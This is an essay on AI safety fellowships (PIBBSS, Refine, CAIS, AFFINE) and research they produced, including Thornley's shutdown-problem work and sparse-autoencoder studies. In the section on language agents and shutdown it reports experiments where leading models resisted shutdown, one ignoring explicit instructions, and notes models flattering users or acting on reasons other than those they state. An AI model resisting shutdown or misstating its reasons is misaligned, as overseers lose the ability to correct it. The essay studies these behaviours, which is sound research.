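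In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked an online forum about the comparison between the two. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied that he thinks evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including the brain's architecture and what it finds rewarding, and the animal then does its own learning. On this view, evolution is more like the engineers who choose how to train a network than like gradient descent. But Byrnes also acknowledged a rival school, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, that gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. A mentor who tells a fellow they are wrong on this point is taking a side in a dispute about brains that a fellow from biology or psychology may know better than the mentor does.

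The mentor is more reliable on facts about machine learning. Developers often train networks with Adam, an algorithm that gives each step some momentum from earlier ones. Grimmer found that Adam does not fit the evolutionary equations unless one alters the momentum term. A fellow who proved a theorem about plain gradient descent and applied it to a commercial language model might learn about this difference only from a reviewer, months later.

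The fellow can also correct the mentor. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* shows that average fitness is guaranteed to rise only when mutation rates are very low, though engineers sometimes speak as if evolution always improved fitness. An argument that treats evolution as a reliable optimiser needs to account for this condition.

Fellows can get some of this help without an assigned mentor. The first PIBBSS retreat, in 2022, included sessions on recognising where an analogy holds and where it fails, and staff could give similar advice to fellows without a mentor. A general session will teach a biologist to look for weak points in the comparison, but someone still has to know technical details such as how the Adam optimiser works.

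### The 2024 dispute over direction

By 2024 PIBBSS had begun to favour projects on present-day systems, and people argued over whether this was wise in the thread under Ryan Kidd's post about his grant. Kidd feared a drift toward mainstream interpretability. He reasoned that AI companies and MATS already supported plenty of applied work, so PIBBSS added most by supporting basic research that existing institutions neglected. He also thought that the large funders had moved away from agent foundations and interpretability.

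The neglect argument is sound in that a small programme gains little by copying a large one, but neglect alone doesn't show that an idea is good. Kidd admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts, and he named PIBBSS as well placed to provide that expertise. This is in tension with his objection, because the experts he trusted were the people changing direction.

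PIBBSS's published list of projects for its 2024 cohort gives Kidd's fear only limited support. Of the 12 projects, one studied sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool that breaks a network's activity down into separate features. Another developed the mathematics behind a less common approach, which studies how structure forms in a network during training. Three others, which few people would call mainstream, were a search for consciousness in language models, a study of how cooperation evolves among them, and an inquiry into the concepts of mind and agency that used a method from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. But the organisers planned to "better balance technical and theoretical diversity" in later cohorts, so they apparently saw some imbalance too.

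Funding has also changed since Kidd wrote. Manifund, the platform he used, reports that he and three other donors gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, an interpretability organisation with roots in pure mathematics. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund chose this success story to help raise money, and one grant is weak evidence about agent foundations, but it does show that a theoretical idea can attract a large funder after a few years of development.

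Nora Ammann replied to Kidd that theories stall without evidence to guide them. She still wanted ambitious research that began with theory and drew on other disciplines, and she did not think PIBBSS should reject every project that had no foreseeable experiment. She thought such projects should look for a way to make predictions about a real system.

Ammann described PIBBSS's aim using "idea readiness levels", adapted from the scale that engineers use to rate how close a technology is to practical use. She wanted PIBBSS to take ideas from levels 1–3 to levels 5–7, where an idea has some early evidence behind it and other researchers have started to discuss it, so it can find support elsewhere. She saw few places where ideas at the lowest levels could be tried out quickly. Her main example was computational mechanics, a method from physics that a PIBBSS affiliate brought to interpretability,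 but she noted that it had arrived relatively mature. The example is therefore not evidence that PIBBSS is good at developing ideas from the lowest levels. Ammann also gave no test for deciding which level an idea has reached, so an enthusiastic mentor could easily rate the same idea two or three levels higher than a sceptical one.

Her limits on machine-learning work (roughly 10–15% of a cohort, with concern above 20%) are also hard to apply. In a cohort of 12, 15% is fewer than two people, and three would be 25%. At least three of the 2024 projects appear to have involved experiments or measurements on language models or their parts, so PIBBSS may have passed her threshold in the same summer she described it. But one of the three was the study of cooperation, which used language models as subjects to test a question from research on cultural evolution. Counting it as machine learning would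 hide where the idea came from. A programme that wants to protect ideas from other disciplines would probably do better to classify projects by the origin of their question than by the system used to test it.

An interpretability mentor in the thread proposed that 10–20% of fellows do empirical work, about half of them in interpretability. At a retreat, this mentor had seen theorists learn about real systems from experimenters, while the experimenters picked up new ideas. That is a reason to include a few experimenters, and it doesn't require the theorists to change their projects.

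Lucas Teixeira, then PIBBSS's research director, made the fullest case for working with current AI systems early. PIBBSS's founders had chosen brains and ant colonies as proxies for a future AI. Teixeira argued that language models are also proxies, and arguably closer ones, though they still differ from the systems people fear. Teixeira preferred to learn from them immediately rather than start with philosophy, move on to mathematics and leave engineering until last.

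Adam Scholl objected to this preference by asking about Darwin, Carnot and Shannon. He agreed that the founders of new fields had usually learned from evidence, but thought their contemporaries would hardly have recognised their methods as good practice. Teixeira replied that Carnot and Shannon had probably benefited a good deal from the industrial advances of their day.

The history partly supports each of them. Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of heat engines dealt with machines that factories were already using, though he reasoned about an ideal engine that nobody could build. Claude Shannon worked out information theory while employed by a telephone company. Both had a working technology close at hand, as Teixeira supposed. Charles Darwin also had plenty of evidence, from his voyage, his study of barnacles and his contact with pigeon breeders, but more than 20 years passed between his return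 to England and *On the Origin of Species*. An organiser who insisted on fast feedback might have turned him away. None of the three would have finished in a three-month fellowship, and we can't tell from famous successes how many people worked in the same way and produced nothing.

The two disagreed less in practice than the examples suggest. Teixeira agreed that new fields change what counts as evidence, and did not want one person's taste to determine the whole programme. Teixeira also thought PIBBSS had more reason to host work that lacked quick feedback because MIRI, long the main institute for agent foundations, had recently changed direction.

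Clem von Stengel defended basic research while accepting much of what Ammann and Teixeira wanted. Von Stengel held that progress on agency, minds and learning is possible, that it benefits hugely from close contact with experiments, and that more people with more perspectives make it more likely. These claims are plausible and hard to test. Von Stengel also expected such work to be of practical use soon. This is more optimistic than the forecast in the 2022 review that the benefits would come mostly through other research, but the two are compatible because indirect benefits can still arrive quickly. Following up on the nine projects from 2022 would be a fair check, since four years is long enough for a result to have influenced an experiment.

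### Shorter timelines and automated research

An idea from another discipline takes time to develop, and the time available depends on when very capable AI arrives. Kidd put the ideal training for people who link theory to experiment at 12 to 24 months. A biologist who finishes the Cape Town fellowship in February 2027 and needs another 18 months to develop her idea will be ready in August 2028. If developers have built very capable AI by then, her work can influence only later systems. This calculation doesn't appear in any source in the 2024 thread, but it implies that shorter timelines favour projects that can affect current practice within months and make a mentor's help in choosing one more valuable.

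Kidd mentioned two situations in which slower theoretical work might still be useful. In the first, AI progress is unexpectedly delayed. The sceptical commenter replied that researchers should hold off on slow projects until they know they have the time. That reply overlooks how long it takes to train researchers. If every programme had waited and a government announced a five-year pause tomorrow, there would be few experts in agent foundations. In the second situation, AI systems do the alignment research and people have to check it. The commenter found this the most persuasive argument for agent foundations, and events since 2024 have made it more pressing.

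Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, described an early attempt to have AI models do alignment research. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a broader attempt. Agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. Five agents worked on each fault at once for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results.

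Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the people could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Two of the three researchers also work at Anthropic, which sells Claude.

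Another part of the study resembles an experiment on steering, with AI agents in place of fellows. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement a human researcher's idea faithfully and could abandon it only after a fair trial. In another 30, they chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

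That conclusion is narrower than it sounds because every agent had read the same survey of human research, so even the runs without a human idea depended on people's earlier work. All the human ideas came from alignment researchers, so the experiment didn't test what an ecologist might have suggested. Despite their freedom, the agents mostly used established methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique, and on power-seeking, 95% used another standard approach. If people behave at all similarly, freedom to choose a question will produce novelty mainly when the person choosing brings something the field lacks.

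The researchers got more original proposals from the agents by having an AI judge reject familiar ones. The judge's novelty score for the winning method rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power-seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two cases are too few to show whether novelty helps in general.

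Among fellowship mentors, the study matters most to those who give newcomers a well-defined fault and a benchmark. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. A programme that steers a biologist toward this work may be training her for a job that software already does cheaply. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks and refine the methods that the agents find. In its summary of the study, Anthropic adds that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. Someone who has studied mimicry for years might predict a kind of deception that nobody measures yet. This is an inference, since neither publication tests people from other disciplines. An agent that can survey the literature on sycophancy could presumably survey the literature on mimicry too.

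The strongest reason to expect a lasting role for human judgement comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where they can't agree on clear criteria. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because an AI trained on that judgement will make mistakes that its reviewers are unlikely to notice. One of their examples is deciding which research directions deserve resources and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. They expect people to set the targets and high-level directions in the early stages of automation.

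Bowkis and colleagues also warn about errors that many studies share. Agents with the same weights and training data may all miss the same problem, and a hundred agreeing results would then be little better evidence than one. They cite the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon it. Scholars from other disciplines might bring assumptions that differ from those of both the agents and the alignment researchers, so their agreement would be more informative. Fellows would lose some of that advantage if their mentors steered them all toward the same few agendas. Nobody has shown that outsiders catch such errors, and an outsider who knows no machine learning may be unable to follow the work.

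Kidd's commenter raised the same doubt about human experts in agent foundations. How much these experts could help check AI-generated theory depends on how quickly people lose the ability to judge ideas more advanced than their own, and the commenter did not expect anyone to know this with certainty.

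## Programmes that asked participants for their own directions

PIBBSS gave its mentorless places to people who already had a promising question, whereas Refine, which ran from August to October 2022, tried to help people find one. Conjecture, an AI safety company, hosted Refine, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on long-term risks.

### Refine's case against assigned mentors

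Adam Shimi, who designed and ran Refine, wanted more conceptual alignment researchers, people who work mainly by proposing and criticising ideas rather than running experiments. He thought none of the existing approaches seemed like a full solution, so he wanted many more people to try different ones. He expected most of these to fall short but hoped that others could build on them.

Shimi blamed the lack of variety partly on how newcomers learned the field. Nearly every programme that trained conceptual researchers relied on established ones as mentors. A mentor who teaches someone to solve a problem also passes on assumptions about what an AI system is and where the danger lies. Shimi called these assumptions ontological commitments and argued that they make it hard for the newcomer to explore a very different approach later. For example, a newcomer whose mentor always describes an advanced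 AI as something that maximises a goal will probably look for safer goals and may never ask whether the description is right.

He also thought that people demanded too much preparation, and that a newcomer could do good conceptual work with basic mathematics, little machine learning and only the main ideas from earlier research. Newcomers who worked alone could get hardly anyone to comment on their ideas, so they struggled to stay motivated or to tell whether their work was relevant.

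Refine therefore combined a little teaching with a lot of feedback. Participants spent two weeks reading and debating the history and philosophy of science, and how researchers can learn anything reliable about alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant developed an idea and discussed it with Shimi, who looked for its assumptions, useful parts and limits. If the discussion raised a promising new question, the participant pursued it. Otherwise they wrote up the idea and started another.

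Shimi called himself a generalist mentor, meaning that he would comment on almost any approach and had no agenda for participants to join. Participants chose their own questions and methods, but he still steered them through his feedback, since he wanted to push their work toward the hardest part of alignment. Five established researchers, including Vanessa Kosoy and Steven Byrnes, agreed to assess at least some participants' work at the end.

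### Five participants and no radically new agenda

Shimi aimed to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas", as distinctive as those of Kosoy or Byrnes. In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he judged that none of the five participants had met this goal. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out a direction. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping the field grow rather than doing its research). The fifth wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

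The participants were much more positive. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Several researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. But he acknowledged that he had also received negative feedback and that some participants had worked on alignment before they arrived.

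He traced the failure to recruitment, selection and the programme's early weeks. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that have long discussed AI risk. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he saw no chance that this advertising would have attracted a linguist or a sociologist. The five participants differed from much of the field in nationality, since four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. But only one was relatively new to alignment, while two had been deeply involved with the field and two had thought about it a lot on their own.

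As for selection, Shimi thought an independent researcher must cope with the financial and emotional strain, generate ideas, learn from mistakes, and want to start immediately. Most participants did well on these points, but each had at least one to improve.

He also regretted how he had used the early weeks. He now thought participants should begin with a broad survey of current research and exercises in finding flaws in people's models of alignment. They did come to understand the problem, but if they had been taught the basics earlier, he would have spent less effort translating their ideas into a form relevant to it.

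This last lesson is in tension with the original case for Refine. The field's assumptions come from current research, and someone who surveys that research in the first week could absorb them much as a mentor's student would. Shimi could reply that people who study many approaches and criticise each one needn't adopt any of them. That seems plausible, but Refine never ran a second cohort, which could have tested it.

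### What Refine could test

Refine provides little evidence that autonomy failed, because Shimi recruited few people who fit his theory. If early contact with established researchers narrows what people can imagine, participants who had been deeply involved with the field might already have absorbed its assumptions. The others had come through communities that share much of the field's vocabulary. An ecologist who had never visited an alignment forum would have been a better test.

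Five people are also too few to show whether such a programme works. Even if each participant had a one-in-five chance of developing a radically new agenda, which would be a remarkable success rate, a cohort of five would produce none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). There was no comparison group either, because programmes with mentors weren't aiming at radically new agendas.

In a later online discussion, a commenter who had talked to Shimi rated Refine more highly than he did. The commenter expected few people to find a truly new direction even in an excellent programme, and thought the most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. By that standard, the two participants with their own research ideas might count as successes. The commenter agreed that three months was clearly too short, but warned that a longer programme could hold people back unless it was very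 flexible.

Another person in the discussion suggested asking established researchers whether participants seemed well on the way to promising new directions. This was a more realistic test for a three-month programme. However, it would leave the judgement to the people whose influence Shimi had wanted to reduce, and they might not recognise a promising idea if it was too different from their own.

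Shimi decided not to run another cohort of Refine, and the disappointing result was only one reason. He had come to doubt the aim of training new researchers with new agendas. He now thought the hard part was working out what people needed to do to solve alignment, and that such training left this job to the next generation. He could see the sense in that if there was plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he led a team at Conjecture that was studying the question directly, and he considered this a better use of his time. He also thought that MATS and PIBBSS now covered much of what Refine had offered, though he doubted that MATS would reach very different kinds of people.

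### How much freedom CAIS gave its philosophers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit founded by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, recruited philosophers through their own discipline's job market. Its advertisement on a philosophy jobs site, *Research Fellow*, offered eight places in San Francisco from 9 January to 4 August 2023. Doctoral students, recent graduates and professors of philosophy could apply, and needed no experience with AI. Each fellow would receive a $60,000 grant and $20,000 for housing.

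Eight such packages would cost $640,000. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) records a larger grant of $1,433,000 that February, recommended by Open Philanthropy. The grant also covered a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them) and prizes for safety competitions at a machine-learning conference, so the cost of the fellowship alone can't be worked out from the total.

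CAIS promised to help fellows "shape and execute" their own research projects on topics related to AI safety. It suggested several topics, including whether AI systems should follow human values or human intentions, how to avoid giving them reasons to seek power, and whether the existing arguments about existential risk were flawed. Fellows could also propose others. When a commenter on Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks's *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (2022) asked whether fellows could continue their current research, Oliver Zhang replied that they could if it fitted the sort of work that excited the organisers. Otherwise, they would have to do it in their free time.

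CAIS therefore steered its fellows toward AI safety but gave them a wide choice of topics within it. A Kant scholar could spend the seven-month fellowship studying whether an AI should follow absolute rules, but not finishing a book about Kant. Fellows could also argue that the field had exaggerated the danger. A mentor who wanted help with a particular agenda would have less reason to encourage that argument.

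The fellows got feedback from many people. Speakers included the philosophers Shelly Kagan and L.A. Paul and the DeepMind alignment researchers Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah. Partway through the fellowship, the fellows posted unfinished papers on the Alignment Forum as *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* and asked for comments.

The Center for AI Safety reports in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* that the fellowship produced 18 original papers. Some dealt with interpretability, and others with corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. The fellowship also led to a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

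### Language agents and arguments against alarm

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote one of the more optimistic papers, "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe", published in *AI & Society* (Center for AI Safety, *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*). A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores its goals, memories and plans as ordinary sentences. An agent organising a party might record the goal, write a guest list and change the plan when somebody declines.

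Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this design would make alignment easier. Training by reward can instil the wrong goal, as when a chatbot learns to flatter, but people can simply write down a language agent's goal. They can also read the agent's plans, whereas a neural network's weights take a great deal of analysis to understand.

All this depends on the written goals and plans controlling what the agent does. The underlying language model still has tendencies from its training, and it may write down one reason and act on another. Developers now also use rewards to train language models for long tasks, so the old difficulties with rewards can return inside the model.

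Later experiments on shutdown offer both sides some support. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown and carried on in 88–95% of runs. When the researchers told them to accept shutdown, the figure fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up, DeepMind researchers explained to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared.

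In most of these cases, a clearer sentence was enough to change the behaviour, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would hope, but Grok 4 ignored a plain instruction. Nothing serious was at stake in the experiment, so it's weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do in an emergency.

Another CAIS fellow, J. Dmitri Gallow, questioned instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to protect themselves and gather resources because these help with almost any goal. Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires and found that they would tend to preserve those desires and keep their options open. Gallow did not find all the tendencies that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had predicted, and concluded that the instrumental convergence argument only weakly supports fears of catastrophe.

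Philosophers have taken up this work. Thorstad cites Gallow while making a related objection, that an agent may have several goals at once. Staying switched on might help an agent finish a task, but it may still accept being switched off if it also cares about what people want. This shows that the fellowship drew philosophers into a debate about AI risk, but not that developers have changed how they build AI systems.

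### Elliott Thornley and incomplete preferences

The fellowship's best-documented research is the work on shutdown by Elliott Thornley, who came from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In a profile under the username EJT, Thornley described earlier work as mostly about the moral importance of future generations and expected future work to be mostly about AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Elliott Thornley* lists papers on coherence and shutdown.

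The first was Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). For about 15 years, people in AI safety had claimed that a competent AI would behave as if it maximised expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood. They cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly proved that any other agent risked choosing a strategy worse than another available to it. Thornley argued that no such theorems exist.

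The dispute depends largely on an assumption called completeness. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. People's preferences are often incomplete. For example, a student may be unable to choose between medicine and music, and still be unable to choose if the medical job pays £100 more. If the student had valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra £100 would have settled the choice. Decision theorists call this kind of incompleteness a preferential gap.

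The usual objection is that gaps lead to bad trades. The student might give up the better-paid medical job for music, then give up music for the medical job without the extra £100. Each swap looks acceptable, but together they leave the student £100 worse off. The student can avoid this by remembering the options they have turned down and refusing anything worse than one of them.

Some readers disputed the paper. One pointed out that the theorems it discussed were obviously real theorems. Thornley accepted that people could call them coherence theorems in a looser sense, but maintained that they did not show that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility.

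Thornley found a use for preferential gaps in the shutdown problem. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. Thornley considered this more an engineering problem than a philosophical one, but expected the solution to consist of conditions on the agent's preferences, a subject decision theorists know well.

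Suppose an agent expects to produce 10 units of whatever it values if it stays on and 4 if someone presses the button, which has a 50% chance of happening. If it does nothing, it can expect 7 units. If it reduces the chance to 10%, it can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so it has a reason to interfere. If we swap the 10 and the 4, it has a reason to press the button itself. Thornley proved more generally that, under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, any preference between the two outcomes leads it to try to influence the button. Exact indifference would solve the problem only until a small change made one outcome slightly better, but a preferential gap can remain after such changes.

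Thornley's freedom to choose his own direction only partly explains how he found this problem. Nate Soares and colleagues had described a broader version of it in alignment research in 2015. Thornley approached it with a tool from decision theory, and the shutdown paper grew out of his entry to the AI Alignment Awards, a research contest.

Researchers with a more conventional apprenticeship also contributed to the idea. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with preferential gaps would choose strategies plainly worse than others. Sami Petersen, then in the MATS programme, presented theorems against this claim in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* grew out of a further exchange with Petersen.

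### From preferences to trained agents

Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) set out the mature version of the proposal. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. An agent with these preferences can prefer one hour of good work to one hour of bad work, but it has no preference between any one-hour trajectory and any two-hour one. Thornley proved that, given some further conditions, such an agent would try to do well while ignoring how likely each trajectory length was, so it would have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown.

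The next question was whether anyone could train an agent this way. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used simple agents that collected coins on a small grid. In this sort of grid, an agent can step on a button that gives it more time before shutdown. The researchers reduced the reward when an agent kept choosing the same length:

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

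Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, and n is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current run's length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has made three long runs and one short one. On the fifth run, choosing a long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, while choosing a short run multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't tell the runs apart, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

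*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to larger networks and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each question offered the model a good and a bad option of each length. Before training, Qwen chose a longer option with 99.5% probability and Llama with 79%. After training, both probabilities were close to 50%, and the models almost never chose a bad option.

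The researchers then gave the models 500 questions of a kind they had not trained on. In each, a model could accept a worse result at every length in exchange for a better chance of a late shutdown. The average probability of accepting fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

These are large reductions, but an agent that fully met Thornley's condition would never accept. The models also answered multiple-choice questions about imagined situations, which is much easier than controlling their behaviour during a real task. Llama seems to have learned a cruder rule than the researchers intended, since it became reluctant to influence shutdown even when this would improve its results at every length. Another weakness, acknowledged in a reply under *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, is that POST alone doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents. According to the same reply,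 exact copies would share the original's lack of preference about shutdown, and the agent would not give anything up to hide them.

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem makes it look. The theorem covers an agent that has not been asked to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that cares about human wishes has a further reason to comply. However, Thornley intended POST as a safeguard for agents whose goals have turned out badly, and such an agent might not care about human wishes.

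Thorstad's other objection, about lost performance, seems stronger. In one of Cullen's grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. An agent that always takes the long run earns 4, while one that chooses at random averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 100, the random agent would average 51. Thorstad notes that the loss can grow without limit as the larger coin becomes more valuable. With two run lengths, the loss is always less than half of what the first agent earns, but few developers would accept a loss close to that.

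The measure of usefulness in these experiments leaves out this loss because it compares the agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense and promises a test of the latter. Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense.

The language-model experiments came just over three years after Thornley's first paper. The fellowship took up only seven months of that time, so anyone judging it in August 2023 would have missed the trained agents. Recruiting from outside the field is not the only possible reason CAIS succeeded where Refine failed. CAIS also gave its fellows more than twice as long, and it admitted people with graduate training in philosophy, some of them already professors.

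### AFFINE's peer tutors

AFFINE, a seminar held near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026, went further than Refine in that its organisers did not expect new research. They wanted newcomers to understand the problem of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and to look for better ways of framing it. The call for applications, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* (2026), listed Thornley and Linda Linsefors, one of Refine's five participants, among the mentors.

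The organisers shared Shimi's concern about inherited assumptions but put more of the blame on incentives. In *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026), they argued that funders and colleagues reward work they can easily assess, and that most programmes expect such work within months. Newcomers can produce it that quickly only by accepting somebody else's framing of the problem. They also thought that AI systems were becoming very good at research within an established framework, which made it more valuable for people to be able to find the right questions.

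Good mentors were too scarce to teach everyone, and the organisers thought that working under one mentor discouraged initiative. So the 30 participants mostly taught one another. Through an app, they could find reading on a topic, offer to explain it, or arrange a session with someone who had offered. A participant who explains an idea to a sceptical biologist, for example, may discover that it rests on an assumption they had never noticed. Mentors still gave talks, ran workshops and met participants individually.

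The organisers found it hard to create freedom from deadlines. They told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. They had some reason to, since the call for applications had mentioned a year-long fellowship for about ten of them, if funding allowed, and the organisers planned to choose people partly by how well they worked with others. One participant recalled that halfway through, the organisers held a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop, because they were concentrating far too much on output that others could easily assess.

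According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, what finally worked was telling participants directly to do ambitious theory, with no experiments and nothing they could make much progress on in a month. This instruction also steered their research. Participants could choose their own questions, but the programme did not suit anyone who wanted to test an idea on a language model.

On ten-point scales, participants gave an average of 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of about seven others. These figures measure satisfaction and friendship better than research, and the organisers said the numbers didn't matter. They believed participants had learned to think more freely but admitted they couldn't measure this. Most participants had some scientific or technical background,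 so the seminar is also weak evidence of how peer tutoring would suit an anthropologist or a lawyer.

For later seminars, the organisers want to introduce the hard problems and the weaknesses of existing models at the start, much as Shimi wished he had done. They also plan to schedule fewer activities and give each participant a mentor for open-ended guidance. Manifund's *AFFINE event prep* gives January as the date of the second seminar and mentions talks with PIBBSS about working together.

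## Four projects traced from question to result

Elliott Thornley's work on shutdown took about three years to get from a philosophical argument to a trained language model. Four other projects connected with PIBBSS are documented well enough to trace at least part of a similar path. They are the work of a cancer researcher, a mathematician, a legal scholar, and a neuroscientist working with a physicist. For two of the projects, nobody has published an account of who chose the question.

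### Matthew Clarke: parts of a model that act together

Before the 2024 fellowship, Matthew Clarke spent about ten years in academic research, mainly modelling the networks that regulate cancer cells. He used these models to look for better treatment combinations and to predict how tumours would become resistant. In an online profile, he describes his move into AI as applying his experience of genetic networks to neural networks.

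Clarke's question came from a debate within interpretability. Engels and colleagues had argued that language models represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, in several dimensions that can't be reduced to single directions. In a funding request, *Salaries for SAE Co-occurrence Project*, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom followed up by asking how many of the parts that interpretability tools find are best understood in groups, and whether a group is ever a better unit to study than its members. Joseph Bloom was Clarke's mentor, and the final write-up credits both men with the concept without recording who had the idea first.

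The tool in question is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small). A single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so researchers can't learn much by reading the list directly. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the list as another one, usually longer, in which nearly every entry is zero:

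f = ReLU(A(x − b) + c), x̂ = Df + b.

Here x is the model's original list, f is the new list, and x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x from f. The matrices A and D and the offsets b and c are what the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the new list, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call each entry of f a latent and try to work out its meaning from the text that activates it. For example, one latent might be active almost only on the word "Friday".

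Interpreting latents one at a time is easiest if they are independent, meaning that knowing whether one is active doesn't help you predict whether another is. If latents i and j are independent and are active on fractions pᵢ and pⱼ of tokens, both are active on a fraction pᵢ × pⱼ. Two independent latents that are each active on 2% of tokens should therefore coincide on 0.04%, or about 820 tokens in a sample of 2.048 million, the size of one of Clarke's samples. If they coincide on 20,000, a researcher who studies either one alone is missing the relationship between them.

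Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) made this comparison in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* for SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. The observed rates were more spread out than they would be if the latents were independent. Many pairs of latents coincided much less often than expected, and a small number coincided more often. PIBBSS describes the pattern as heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than a simple model of chance predicts. The researchers concluded that most latents are independent. But latents that coincide less often than expected by chance aren't independent, so it is safer to say that most latents did not belong to a cluster.

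To find the clusters, they scored each pair of latents by the number of tokens on which both were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. Suppose one latent is active on 100 tokens, another on 80, and both on 60. At least one is active on 120, so the score is 0.5. The researchers then linked the latents in a network, using the scores as link strengths, and removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. A biologist who studies gene regulation would recognize this procedure, although Clarke doesn't say he took it from that field.

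One cluster in GPT-2 Small has a latent for each day of the week and an eighth latent in the middle. The eighth looks like a second latent for Tuesday when examined alone, but in combination with the others it marks whether the day's token lacks a preceding space. A researcher who looked only at the text that most strongly activates it would have mislabeled it.

In Gemma, a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of" are both active on "most of". Their relative strength varies with the quantity, so "many of" activates the "some of" latent more strongly, while "almost all of" activates the "all of" latent more strongly. Clarke and his co-authors call this composition, because the meaning of the mixture follows from the meanings of its parts. They attribute other clusters to ambiguity. Several latents for different uses of "how" become active when a phrase could be read as either a question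 or a statement, and they suggest that this could help measure a model's uncertainty about what a user means.

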